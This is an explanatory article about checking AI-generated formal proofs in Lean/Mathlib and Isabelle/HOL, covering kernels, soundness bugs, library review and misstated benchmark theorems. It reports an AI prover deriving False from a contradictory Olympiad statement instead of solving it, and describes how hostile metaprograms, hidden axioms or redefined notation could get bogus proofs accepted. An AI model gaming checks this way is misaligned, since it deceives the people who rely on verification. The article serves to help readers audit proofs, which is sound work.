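# Checking AI-generated proofs in Mathlib and Isabelle/HOL, and the risk that a prover exploits a flaw in the checker

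## What a formal proof is and what checks it

A formal proof is a mathematical proof that a computer has checked step by step against the basic rules of logic. An author writes definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts or rejects them. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Isabelle dates from 1986 and was developed at Cambridge and the Technical University of Munich. A third system, Rocq, was called Coq until 2025.

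For decades people wrote formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that one such project, a proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems now translate written mathematics into formal code (autoformalisation), and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all of that, so belief in the result has to depend on the program that checked it and on knowing exactly what that program checks.

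### One small theorem, twice

Here is a complete Lean file:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem double_two : double 2 = 4 := by rfl
```

And here is the same mathematics in Isabelle/HOL:

```isabelle
definition double :: "nat ⇒ nat" where
  "double n = n + n"

theorem double_two: "double 2 = 4"
  by (simp add: double_def)
```

Both begin by defining `double`, a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, and then state the theorem `double 2 = 4` under the name `double_two`. The proof is whatever follows the word `by`. A reader who trusts the checker can skip the proof, however long it is, but still has to read the definition. If the definition used `n * n` instead of `n + n`, both systems would still accept the theorem, because 2 × 2 is also 4, but `double` would square its input instead of doubling it.

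### From typed text to a proof term in Lean

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programming sense. A proof of `2 + 2 = 4` is a value of the type `2 + 2 = 4`, just as `7` is a value of type `Nat`. The programmer Dan Abramov stresses that Lean does not work out whether a statement is true when someone writes it down; the author has to supply the value. False statements are also types, but they have no values. Checking a proof therefore means confirming that a value has the type its author gave it, which compilers do routinely.

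Lean processes the typed text before that check, in a stage called elaboration. It first fills in what the author left out, here that `2` and `4` are natural numbers. It then runs the tactics, which are small programs that each construct a piece of a proof. `rfl` is about the simplest tactic, and others rewrite formulas or search through hundreds of known lemmas. The result is a proof term, an expression in a minimal language. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, a project to build and verify a second checker for Lean, formally describes that language using six kinds of expression: variables, universes (the types of types), named constants, functions, applications of a function to an argument, and "for all" types. The official checker's version has a few more.

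For `double_two` the term is, in substance, `Eq.refl (double 2)`. `Eq.refl` is the rule that everything equals itself, so this term has the type `double 2 = double 2`. The theorem needs the type `double 2 = 4`. Now the kernel comes in, the part of a proof assistant that has the last word on whether a proof is valid. One of its rules, in simplified form, is

$$\frac{\Gamma \vdash e : \alpha \qquad \Gamma \vdash \alpha \equiv \beta}{\Gamma \vdash e : \beta}$$

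which reads: if, in a context Γ, the term *e* has type α, and α and β are equal by definition and computation, then *e* also has type β. The kernel unfolds `double 2` to `2 + 2`, computes 4, finds that the two types agree, and accepts.

The tactics do not have to be correct. If a buggy tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it, whether a person, a search program or a language model chose the tactic. Lean can also write the finished term to a data file, called a proof export, so that somebody who distrusts the official kernel can check it with a different program. Logicians call this possibility the de Bruijn criterion.

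### Isabelle keeps the theorem and drops the proof

*What is a formal proof?* (2016), a post by the logician Andrej Bauer on Mathematics and Computation, describes a formal proof as a complete derivation tree, with axioms at the leaves, the theorem at the root, and one rule of inference applied at each step. Lean stores an encoding of this tree, while Isabelle goes through the same kind of steps but normally keeps only the theorem.

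Discarding the steps of a proof after checking them was originally a way to save memory. Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, gives the history in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte, and stored proofs filled it. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner designed ML, a programming language in which a programmer can restrict a data type so that only a fixed set of functions can create values of it. He made "theorem" such a type. Its starting values are instances of axioms, and the functions that produce new values are the rules of inference. Code elsewhere in the system can pass theorems around and combine them, but the ML compiler rejects any program that tries to create one in another way. Paulson quotes a comparison with a lecturer at a small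 blackboard who erases the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

In the Isabelle file above, `simp` obtains from the kernel the theorem `double 2 = 2 + 2`, an instance of the definition. It then obtains `2 + 2 = 4` through further kernel steps and applies the transitivity rule to the two theorems to get `double 2 = 4`. Isabelle then discards the intermediate theorems.

Under the LCF design, Isabelle doesn't normally produce a certificate that a sceptic could check elsewhere, so the sceptic has to trust the kernel, although Isabelle can record proof terms on request. Most of the kernel is in one file, `thm.ML`, but the trusted code extends beyond it, according to a message on the Isabelle mailing list. Paulson offers sceptics a third safeguard, proof scripts that a mathematician can follow without trusting any software, though this is harder to provide when the scripts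 run to 13 million lines.

### Why Lean's kernel is larger

The two systems also implement different logics. Isabelle supports several, but Eberl notes in *The Archive of Formal Proofs* that in practice people mostly use higher-order logic (the HOL in Isabelle/HOL), which is simpler and less expressive than Lean's logic. Its types include numbers, truth values, lists, and functions from one type to another. These types can't refer to values, so an author who needs a list of numbers of length *n* has to use the type "list of numbers" and keep track of the length as a separate fact. Lean's logic is a dependent type theory, in which types can refer to values, so lists of length *n* have a different type for each *n*.

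This convenience makes Lean's kernel more complicated. A list of length `double 2` and a list of length `4` should have the same type, and the kernel has to compute to check that they do, so it contains an evaluator. It also contains rules for inductive types (types generated by a list of constructors, as zero and "successor" generate the natural numbers) and for recursion over them. Higher-order logic doesn't need any of this in its kernel. Isabelle constructs a recursive data type as the least fixed point of an operation on sets, and proves by induction that a recursive function exists. This happens outside the kernel, and a mistake in the construction can't produce a false theorem, because every step still has to pass through the same few rules.

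In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) borrows Bertrand Russell's phrase and calls building recursion into the kernel theft and deriving it from something smaller honest toil. He admits that he isn't sure why dependent type theories can't derive it. He has a side in this argument, but the record partly supports him. The kernel of HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle, is about 500 lines long by a Hacker News commenter's count, and Paulson ranks it above his own system for soundness. But according to Carneiro's history of Lean, Lean 3 also had inductive types in its kernel, and nobody reported a soundness bug in that kernel during its whole release history. Soundness bugs were reported only with Lean 4, whose kernel added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, all for performance. This suggests that the bugs come less from dependent types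 themselves than from features added to a kernel for speed, although far fewer people, and no capable AI systems, were looking for bugs in Lean 3.

### Why one proof of False is enough

A soundness bug is an error that lets the checker accept a proof of something false. Even if the error arises in an obscure corner of mathematics, it undermines the checker everywhere, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose someone has proved both *P* and not-*P*. Then "*P* or *Q*" follows from *P*, for any statement *Q*. Not-*P* rules out *P*, so *Q* must hold.

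Lean packages this as a proposition named `False`, which has no constructors and hence no proofs. An argument by cases on a proof of `False` has no cases to deal with, so it is complete at once, whatever the goal:

```lean
theorem anything (h : False) : 2 + 2 = 5 := h.elim
```

Given a value `h` of type `False`, the same line would prove the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. *The Math Is Haunted*, another of Abramov's tutorials on overreacted, derives a contradiction by adding one bad axiom. Lean then accepts 2 + 2 = 6 while 2 + 2 ≠ 6 remains provable, and any other statement follows from the two together.

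For this reason, people who find a soundness bug demonstrate it with a checked proof of `False`. But an author can also hide the contradiction inside a proof of a serious mathematical claim, as Ramana Kumar showed in July 2026 when Lean accepted his bogus refutation of the Collatz conjecture. A soundness bug doesn't make existing theorems wrong. It affects a proof only if checking that proof triggers the bug. Honest authors rarely trigger one by accident, so the main concern is an author, human or machine, who is looking for one.

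### Where a checked proof can still mislead

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the check to be worth believing. Introductions tend to make it sound tiny. The software company LambdaClass, in *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems*, tells readers that the kernel is the only thing they need to trust. That is roughly right for an honest author who has stated the theorem correctly. Paulson, in 2022, considered the other case, a contractor who cuts corners in a verification and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on screen, and thought that planning against it smacked of paranoia. Lean's official manual has since moved to the paranoid side. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to mislead or to exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed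 AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. With an author of that kind in mind, there are seven layers to worry about:

1. The statement may differ from the theorem on paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip is harmless, since no proof of it will pass. A slip that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is worse.

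2. The definitions beneath the statement may be wrong, as with `n * n` above. In research mathematics they can be long: the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of them.

3. The proof may rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, one picks an element from any non-empty type, and one makes related elements equal in a quotient. An author can declare more. There is also `sorry`, a placeholder for a proof that nobody has supplied yet, which Isabelle has under the same name. Lean turns it into an axiom, and a theorem whose own proof is complete still gets its check marks in the editor when some lemma it uses ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` brings both to light.

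4. Code that runs during checking may interfere. Lean files can contain metaprograms, programs that run while Lean processes the file. Every tactic is one. A hostile metaprogram can insert a theorem that the kernel never saw, change what the notation in a statement means, or attack the computer itself, after which, the Lean Language Reference warns, no further check means anything. When Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug in July 2026 that only a metaprogram could exploit, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) remarked that such programs already had "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted. Buzzard ran Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox for this reason.

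5. The kernel may have a soundness bug. Here an independent checker can help, provided that it doesn't share the bug or have an exploitable one of its own.

6. The logic itself may be inconsistent, in which case a perfect kernel would faithfully certify nonsense. Carneiro proved in earlier work that Lean's type theory is consistent if standard set theory (ZFC) is, together with *n* inaccessible cardinals for every *n*; these are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, tighten the link. A formula of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of them, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessibles. Few mathematicians lose sleep over this layer. One gap is that Carneiro's original proof does not directly cover some features that Lean 4 added, nested inductive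 types among them.

7. The compiler, the runtime and the hardware may fail under a correct kernel. Lean now ships with a kernel that has a formal proof of consistency, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, still expects any remaining errors to sit in the compiler that built it or in the runtime, including the library for large numbers. Some proofs lean on the compiler much more directly. Lean has an option to run a calculation as compiled code and admit the answer through an axiom, which is fast, and which makes the compiler, along with every hand-optimised replacement for a library function, part of what the reader has to trust.

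## How Mathlib and the Archive of Formal Proofs accept and maintain proofs

Most of the definitions that a formal statement relies on come from a library. A theorem about manifolds in Lean uses Mathlib's definition of a manifold, and Isabelle users take definitions from the files that ship with Isabelle or from the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP). Mathlib is a single codebase whose parts must all work together, and an experienced user reads every change before it is added. The AFP is a collection of separate developments, and its editors require much less of a submission.

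*Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) gives most of the Mathlib figures below. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) gives Mathlib's line count, and the AFP figures come from Eberl, an AFP editor.

| | Mathlib | AFP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 1.9 million (August 2025) | 5.3 million (September 2025) |
| Contents | 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions (August 2026) | 300,000 lemmas in 929 entries (September 2025) |
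| Contributors | 770 (August 2026) | 566 (September 2025) |
| People who can accept material | 28 maintainers (August 2026) | 8 editors (September 2025) |

The comparison is rough because Lean generates many of Mathlib's theorems automatically and about half of the AFP's entries verify particular algorithms. By these figures, the two libraries together are still much shorter than Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

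### A contribution to Mathlib

The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* advises anyone who wants to add a theorem to Mathlib to start by asking on Zulip, the community's chat site, whether the topic is in scope. Material that mathematics departments teach or study usually is. But the maintainers also need to know the area well enough to look after the code for years. For topics outside their expertise, the guide recommends starting a separate repository that uses Mathlib, such as the one for combinatorial game theory.

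She then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that other people can comment on line by line. In it, she must disclose any use of AI. Small requests get quicker answers. Servers build Mathlib with her change, and the build fails if anything contains `sorry` or doesn't compile. The build also checks for added axioms and for code that tampers with Lean's record of accepted theorems.

The automated checks include linters, programs that look for bad habits in valid code. In August 2025 Mathlib had 26 linters of its own that inspect each command as typed, 10 more from libraries it depends on, and 17 that inspect the finished definitions and theorems. Many of them enforce formatting or point out obsolete commands, but a few look for possible mathematical mistakes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 (so 2 − 5 = 0), and one prototype linter flags it unless a suitable assumption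 is in force. Another linter flags sections within a file that are never closed. If someone later moves that code, the section's assumptions can carry over to the material after it and change the meaning of the theorems there.

Once the build passes, the pull request appears on the review queue. Labels show who has to act next. A reviewer who wants changes adds the "awaiting-author" label, and the contributor removes it after addressing the comments. A bot posts a summary of renamed lemmas, changed imports and new technical debt (shortcuts that somebody will have to clean up later).

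Anyone may review a pull request to Mathlib, but the 28 maintainers have the final say. There are also 32 designated reviewers, people with a history of helpful reviews, whose approval moves a request up the maintainers' list. About a third of merged requests were first approved by one of these reviewers. Baanen and colleagues compare the reviewers to a journal's referees and the maintainers to its editors.

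After a maintainer approves a change, a bot called bors combines it with whatever other people have added in the meantime, builds the library again, and merges the change only if everything passes. The main version of Mathlib therefore always compiles.

### What reviewers look for once the build passes

Lean has already checked the proof by the time a reviewer opens the pull request. The Lean community's *Mathlib's values* describes the remaining work with the slogan "zero sorrys is a starting point, not an end point".

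Reviewers pay the most attention to definitions, because Lean can check that a definition is well formed but not that it matches what its author meant. A participant on Lean Zulip describes a typical mistake, a definition that is right for commutative rings but subtly wrong for noncommutative ones. People would usually notice when they tried to prove the general theorem and got stuck. Reviewers therefore want a new definition to come with basic lemmas, which make it usable and also test it. For example, a `double` wrongly defined as `n * n` passes `double 2 = 4` but fails `double 3 = 6`.

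Two correct definitions of the same concept can differ a lot in how easy they are to use. Introductions to dependent type theory often define lists of length *n* from scratch. According to the Lean community's *Pull Request Review Guide*, Mathlib instead uses an ordinary list with a proof that its length is *n*, so most list operations carry over with little extra work. It is hard to predict which definition will work better. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, a survey of how Mathlib's definitions came about, describes a long process of trial and error in which people prove standard theorems from several candidate definitions and drop the unwieldy ones.

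Reviewers also push for more generality than most textbooks offer. Mathlib's calculus covers the *p*-adic numbers as well as the reals, and its manifolds can be infinite-dimensional. If a theorem holds without assuming compactness, a reviewer will want that assumption removed, since otherwise everyone who uses the theorem has to prove compactness first. This generality makes it hard for newcomers to find things. They ask whether Mathlib is missing vector spaces, which it has as a special case of modules, or they prove a result that is already there in a more general form under another name.

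Names follow a strict scheme so that people can guess what a lemma is called among 285,000 theorems. In one example from the review guide, a lemma called `inv_is_unit_times_self_eq_1` should be named `IsUnit.inv_val_mul`. Lemmas also have to go in the right file. Contributors often put a lemma where it seems to belong, find that its proof needs a tool from elsewhere, and import the tool. As these imports accumulate, basic files come to depend on advanced ones, and Lean can't start checking a file until it has finished everything the file imports. A basic file on normed spaces once imported the theory of operator norms this way, and somebody had to write a separate pull request to undo it.

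Reviewers give even the proofs some scrutiny, to keep them maintainable. In one example from the guide, a reviewer asked whether an existing lemma could replace most of an argument, and the proof went from ten lines to three. A Mathlib linter now warns about a common pattern in which a general simplification step is followed by a step that needs the formula in one exact form. Such a proof can break when someone adds a new rule to the simplifier.

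Rothgang adds a reason unrelated to quality, which is to catch bad actors and malicious code. He says this isn't a problem for very small groups.

*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often review changes code that already builds. Its dataset, drawn from closed pull requests to Mathlib, includes recovered versions that had passed the build. In 3,687 of the 11,409 merged requests, about a third, the contributor revised the code after it had passed. The true share could be higher, since old build records are incomplete. But some of these revisions must have been the contributor's own second thoughts, and the count doesn't separate them from changes that a reviewer asked for.

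Xie and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the reviewing. They showed OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4 (since superseded), 500 versions that maintainers had accepted and 500 that were later revised or never merged. When given the fullest information, including the contributor's description, Codex approved 92% of the accepted versions but rejected only 12% of the others. Nobody gave human experts the same test, so it is unclear how much of a reviewer's judgement anyone could reproduce from the code alone.

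### How one design slowed down the whole library

A poor choice of definition can cause problems even when every theorem involved is true, as Mathlib's treatment of ordered algebra shows. A commutative monoid is a set with an addition-like operation, such as the natural numbers with +. Many monoids also have an ordering that respects the operation, meaning that if *a* ≤ *b*, then *a* + *c* ≤ *b* + *c*. Mathlib used to combine the operation, the ordering and this compatibility rule in a single definition, `OrderedCommMonoid`.

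This was convenient to write, but it led to many packages. A monoid can be strengthened to a group, and a partial order to a linear order, in which any two elements are comparable. This gives four combinations, each with its own definition. With *m* algebraic structures and *n* kinds of order, there can be up to *m* × *n* packages.

When someone applies a theorem about commutative monoids to the integers, Lean searches for a proof that the integers form one, using a mechanism called typeclass inference. An ordered monoid is a monoid, so the search also went through all the ordered structures, even when the theorem had nothing to do with order. Failed searches were the slowest, because Lean stops only after trying every route, and they were common, because tactics run many searches that are likely to fail.

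Yuyang Zhao split the packages into separate assumptions. An author now writes three, `CommMonoid`, `PartialOrder` and `IsOrderedMonoid`, and changes only the first to go from monoids to groups. The new version is wordier, but it cut the time Lean spends on typeclass inference across Mathlib by 20% and made the whole library compile 6% faster. Anne Baanen made a similar change to the definitions for structure-preserving maps, which reduced the number of processor instructions in a full build by 19%.

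Mathlib had good reasons to prefer packages under Lean 3, but the tradeoffs changed with Lean 4. Reviewers therefore can't always prevent this kind of problem, and the library also needs people who can redesign a definition after thousands of theorems have come to depend on it.

### The review queue

Reviewers with this sort of judgement are scarce. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Brasca, 2022) reported more than 500 open pull requests, with around 160 awaiting review. The Mathlib dashboard (2024) showed 1,065 open requests on 16 September. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 in August 2025, and the Lean community's contribution guide reported just under 2,000 in September 2025.

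Most open requests aren't waiting for a reviewer, because they are unfinished, need a response from their author, or depend on another request that hasn't been merged. The *Roadmap* of the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that supports the library, counts around 300 requests in the review backlog, with a median wait of about two weeks. The backlog is perhaps twice its 2022 size, while the number of open requests has roughly quadrupled, although the sources may count differently. The Initiative planned to hire a professional editorial team of research mathematicians, and aimed to answer 90% of review rounds within a week by September 2026.

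The number of maintainers has barely changed, from around 30 in 2025 to 28 a year later. Reviewers take time to train, and according to the community's guide, a newcomer needs several months before they can judge how a contribution fits into the library. In March 2026 Yaël Dillies and Andrew Yang, with help from Rothgang, held the first Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp over four days in Stockholm. Participants heard lectures on topics such as how to state a theorem "correctly" for Mathlib, then reviewed real pull requests in groups while the lecturers checked their reviews.

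*Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026* (Hannah and Rida, 2026), a post on the community's blog, describes the bootcamp from the perspective of two graduate students. Rida had been reviewing for two years and still struggled to suggest more than small points of style. Hannah had never reviewed for Mathlib, and learned to phrase her doubts as questions to the contributor. Both kept reviewing afterwards. The next bootcamp is due in January 2027 near Bonn, but training at most a few dozen people a year will not shorten the review queue quickly.

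### A submission to the AFP

Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) in 2004, partly to collect Isabelle proofs and partly so that Isabelle's developers could see what a proposed change would break. Basic material goes into the Isabelle distribution, roughly 900,000 lines that every user downloads and only about 15 people can change. Everything more specialised goes to the AFP. For example, complex analysis is in the distribution, and the Riemann zeta function is in the AFP.

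An author submits a complete development and an abstract to the Archive of Formal Proofs through a web form. The development must run on the current release of Isabelle and produce a readable PDF. Two of the mandatory rules on the Archive's *Entry Submission* page concern soundness. The files may not use `sorry` or `smt_oracle`, a setting under which Isabelle accepts an external solver's answer without rechecking it. The other rules are meant to keep proofs from breaking. Authors may not leave in `sledgehammer`, the command that searches for a proof, or `back`, which makes a step try its next alternative result. They also may not refer to variable names that Isabelle generated, such as `xa`, because a later version might generate different ones. A server builds the submission in a sandbox, a linter checks most of the rules, and then an editor picks it up.

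The front page of the Archive of Formal Proofs describes it as organised like a scientific journal, with refereed submissions and an ISSN. Eberl more modestly compares it to a data repository such as Zenodo. The editor who picks up a submission nearly always referees it alone, which takes from a few days to several weeks. Editors want an entry to be non-trivial, well explained and "honest", by which Eberl means that it formalises what it claims to formalise. He says they often lack the time and expertise to guarantee honesty in this sense. Acceptance therefore means that Isabelle checked the proofs and someone competent looked at the files, but it is much weaker evidence than a Mathlib review that the definitions are right.

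The archive's low bar for acceptance lets it take in a lot of material. In 2026 a team of three, Arthur Freitas Ramos, David Barros Hulak and Ruy de Queiroz, published more than 30 entries, on subjects from Napoleon's theorem to the Banach–Tarski paradox. Mathlib's reviewers would probably have taken far longer to review the same amount of work.

Accepted entries appear on the Archive's website at once. The author has to agree to maintain the entry or name someone who will. She can keep improving it in a development version, while the public version stays fixed until the next Isabelle release. Releases come about every nine months, and at each one the development version becomes the public one and the old version remains available. Changes should be "mostly monotone", meaning that authors add material without reworking what is there, so that entries built on top keep working. Anyone who wants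 to overhaul an entry's main definitions is supposed to submit a new entry, though according to Eberl, nobody checks or enforces this.

### Who repairs the proofs

Changes to a proof assistant can stop existing proofs from compiling. Mathlib's maintainers accept responsibility for every line indefinitely. A contributor who changes a definition has to repair everything in the library that the change breaks before it can be accepted. New versions of Lean come out every month, and the community tests Mathlib against Lean's nightly builds to catch problems early. The largest repair was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was effectively a new language. Volunteers ported about a million lines in ten months, using a program for part of the translation, and left more than 5,000 notes on workarounds. Around 1,500 of those notes remained in August 2025.

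The AFP's rules make authors responsible for maintaining their entries, but Eberl calls it unrealistic to expect them all to keep up with Isabelle indefinitely. In practice, whoever breaks an entry fixes it, usually within a week or two. A developer who improves Isabelle's basic library may therefore have to repair other people's proofs on unfamiliar subjects, which Eberl admits can stifle innovation. By 2024, finding out what a change had broken often took one to two hours on a high-end server, even without the slowest entries. A system that spreads the work over eight machines has since cut that to about 45 minutes.

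Proofs outside either library have no such protection. Lean projects that build on Mathlib get warnings for several months when a name changes, but their owners must make the repairs themselves. Eberl says that Isabelle developments outside the AFP quickly decay unless a company or a large research group maintains them, and gives Jeremy Avigad's formal proof of the prime number theorem as a sad example.

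The designs differ more in what happens to bad structure. In the AFP, material on polynomials in several variables is scattered over half a dozen entries that are about other things and import one another. Everyone agrees it belongs in one place, but Eberl says the problem isn't bad enough for anyone to clean up. A redesign like Zhao's would be difficult there, because it rewrites the interface that other authors rely on. But most AFP entries aren't used by any other entry, so a clumsy definition usually harms only its own author. In Mathlib a clumsy definition can slow down everybody, so it gets a stricter review and, eventually, a repair.

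Some people in the Lean community want both arrangements. Myers (2025) argued on Zulip that an integrated library doesn't have to live in one repository, and that Mathlib may need several once it is 10 to 100 times larger. LeanPool, a newer project, collects significant Lean developments outside Mathlib and allows duplicate or conflicting definitions. Rothgang calls it "AFP for Lean" in a set of slides. The AFP's build servers belong to Nipkow's group in Munich, and Eberl said in September 2025 that the group would soon dissolve, with no settled plan for who would pay for the machines.

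## Checking that the formal statement says what is meant

Mathlib's reviewers and the AFP's editors read contributions before accepting them, but many AI-written proofs are published in repositories without any such review. A reader first has to find out which theorem the code proves. The kernel can't check whether it is the theorem the author meant, because it has no access to the English sentence the author had in mind.

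### Two mistakes about zero

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive integers: if *n* is at least 3, no positive *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. The false version in Kevin Buzzard's Xena post of November 2026 amounts to this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The variables range over `ℕ`, which includes 0, so 0³ + 5³ = 5³ is a counterexample. Adding the assumptions `a > 0` and `b > 0` repairs the statement.

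The same oversight can also make a hard theorem easy. FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems for testing AI provers, contains this one:

```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

The original problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer *n*, the terms *a_d* over all divisors *d* of *n* add up to 2ⁿ. It asks for a proof that *n* divides *a_n*, which is nontrivial. The Lean version drops the word "positive". Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so at *n* = 0 the hypothesis `ha` equates an empty sum, which is 0, with 2⁰, which is 1. No sequence satisfies this, so the theorem is vacuously true. A prover can put *n* = 0 into `ha`, obtain 0 = 1, and finish, since anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, although it contains no argument about divisors.

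At least one AI model has used a flaw of this kind. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist about an infinite periodic word whose shortest period is *N*. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below *N* is a period. Zero is below *N* and counts as a period, because shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged, so the hypotheses contradicted each other. A model derived `False` from them in a few lines without doing any of the combinatorics. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

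A formal statement can also be consistent but weaker than the intended one. Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved problem 124 on the list of Paul Erdős's open problems, but the formulation was weaker than Erdős had meant, and nobody noticed until Aristotle produced a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of a hard theorem is a good reason to reread the statement.

### How common misstatements are in benchmarks

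Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for these mistakes and ran them on five widely used Lean benchmarks. Counting forks and corrected editions separately, they covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems. The programs reported 4,833 findings, most of them warnings. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, so division by 0 gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative number. The programs warn when they can't prove that a statement avoids such inputs, but many of the statements they flag will be fine.

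The more serious findings are the 398 that come with a mechanical certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. Half of these (199) are axioms in the problem files of a single benchmark, ProverBench. They are defects, because a prover could cite the axiom instead of proving anything, but they aren't mistranslations. Without them, there are about two certified defects per hundred problems. FormalMath, the largest collection, has 2.5 per hundred.

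The true rate of misstatement must be higher, because a program of this kind can't detect a statement that is consistent and true but about the wrong thing. The audit doesn't estimate how common such statements are. Human judgement isn't fully reliable either. The audit's first example of a missing hypothesis is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The assumption isn't needed, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider it essential. Given the axiom of choice, which ordinary Lean mathematics uses, every subspace has a complement in any dimension, so the Lean version is a correct generalisation.

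The defects can raise or lower a prover's score. The two provers tested solved none of the 20 problems whose original statements were unprovable. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Many statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises, had been too weak, and correcting them lowered the scores.

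AI models can help to find such errors. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, judged 92 problems with known labels. They found about nine in ten of the errors, but at least 70% of the errors they flagged were false alarms. They did worst at the most important task, recognising that a translation had changed the meaning.

Meta ran into this problem on a larger scale with its translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into around 500,000 lines of Lean, announced in spring 2026. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the reaction on the Lean community's chat site. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find a single formalised statement in it without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had proved what was already in Mathlib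 and failed on everything else. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote only critics, so this may not be a fair picture of all 26 books. It is still a warning against relying on one model to check that another translated a statement correctly.

### How to read a formal statement

These failures suggest a procedure for a reader who knows the mathematics and some Lean.

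1. Find the headline theorem. A repository can contain thousands of theorems, of which only one or a few carry the claim. OpenAI made this easy in a release of August 2026. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, one file lists the twelve main results with the name of each Lean declaration, where to find it, and the axioms it uses. A reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. The same file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", so a human still had to do the reading.

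2. Unfold the definitions. For each term in the statement that doesn't come from a trusted library, the reader opens its definition, and then the definitions that this one uses, until only library terms are left. She can skip the lemmas and proofs on the way. Familiar names need care, because an author can define a private `riemannZeta` inside a namespace and the theorem will look the same. Spelling mistakes are another trap. Under Lean's default settings, a mistyped name can become a hidden extra variable instead of an error, so it is worth switching that feature (`autoImplicit`) off.

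3. Test the definitions on known cases. One FormalMath problem uses the expression *b*² − 4*b* + 5 with *b* a natural number. At *b* = 1 this should be 2, but Lean computes 5, because 1 − 4 stops at 0. A single evaluation exposes the mistake. For more abstract definitions, the equivalent is to prove a standard fact, such as the order of a well-known group.

4. Look for contradictory hypotheses. The most direct way is to exhibit one object that satisfies all of them. Somebody who tried to construct a single periodic word for the Olympiad problem would have got stuck at period 0. Isabelle users also have Nitpick, which searches for small counterexamples, and Quickcheck, which tries random values. Lean's richer types make such tools harder to build.

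5. Distrust the notation. A Lean file can declare that, from now on, `+` means multiplication, after which `3 + 3 = 9` is a theorem. The kernel never sees the symbol, only the term behind it, and that term is correct.

The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk named this last problem Pollack-inconsistency, after his colleague Randy Pollack, who had written about what it takes to believe a machine-checked proof. Roughly, a proof assistant is Pollack-inconsistent if it can display genuine theorems as formulas that would contradict each other if typed back in. A system with a perfect kernel can still be Pollack-inconsistent, because the fault lies in how it prints and reads formulas. Wiedijk found that many proof assistants had the problem, and thought that a small change to the printing code could fix it.

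Lean's `pp.all` option prints a statement with notation turned off and every name in full, which is ugly but much harder to misread. If the proof's author may also have tampered with the display, it is safer for readers to write the statement themselves in a clean file and have a program compare it with the author's version.

### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

The work of checking a formal statement depends mostly on how much of its vocabulary is already in a vetted library. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that this leaves "little room for rigging". A number theorist could check the statement quickly.

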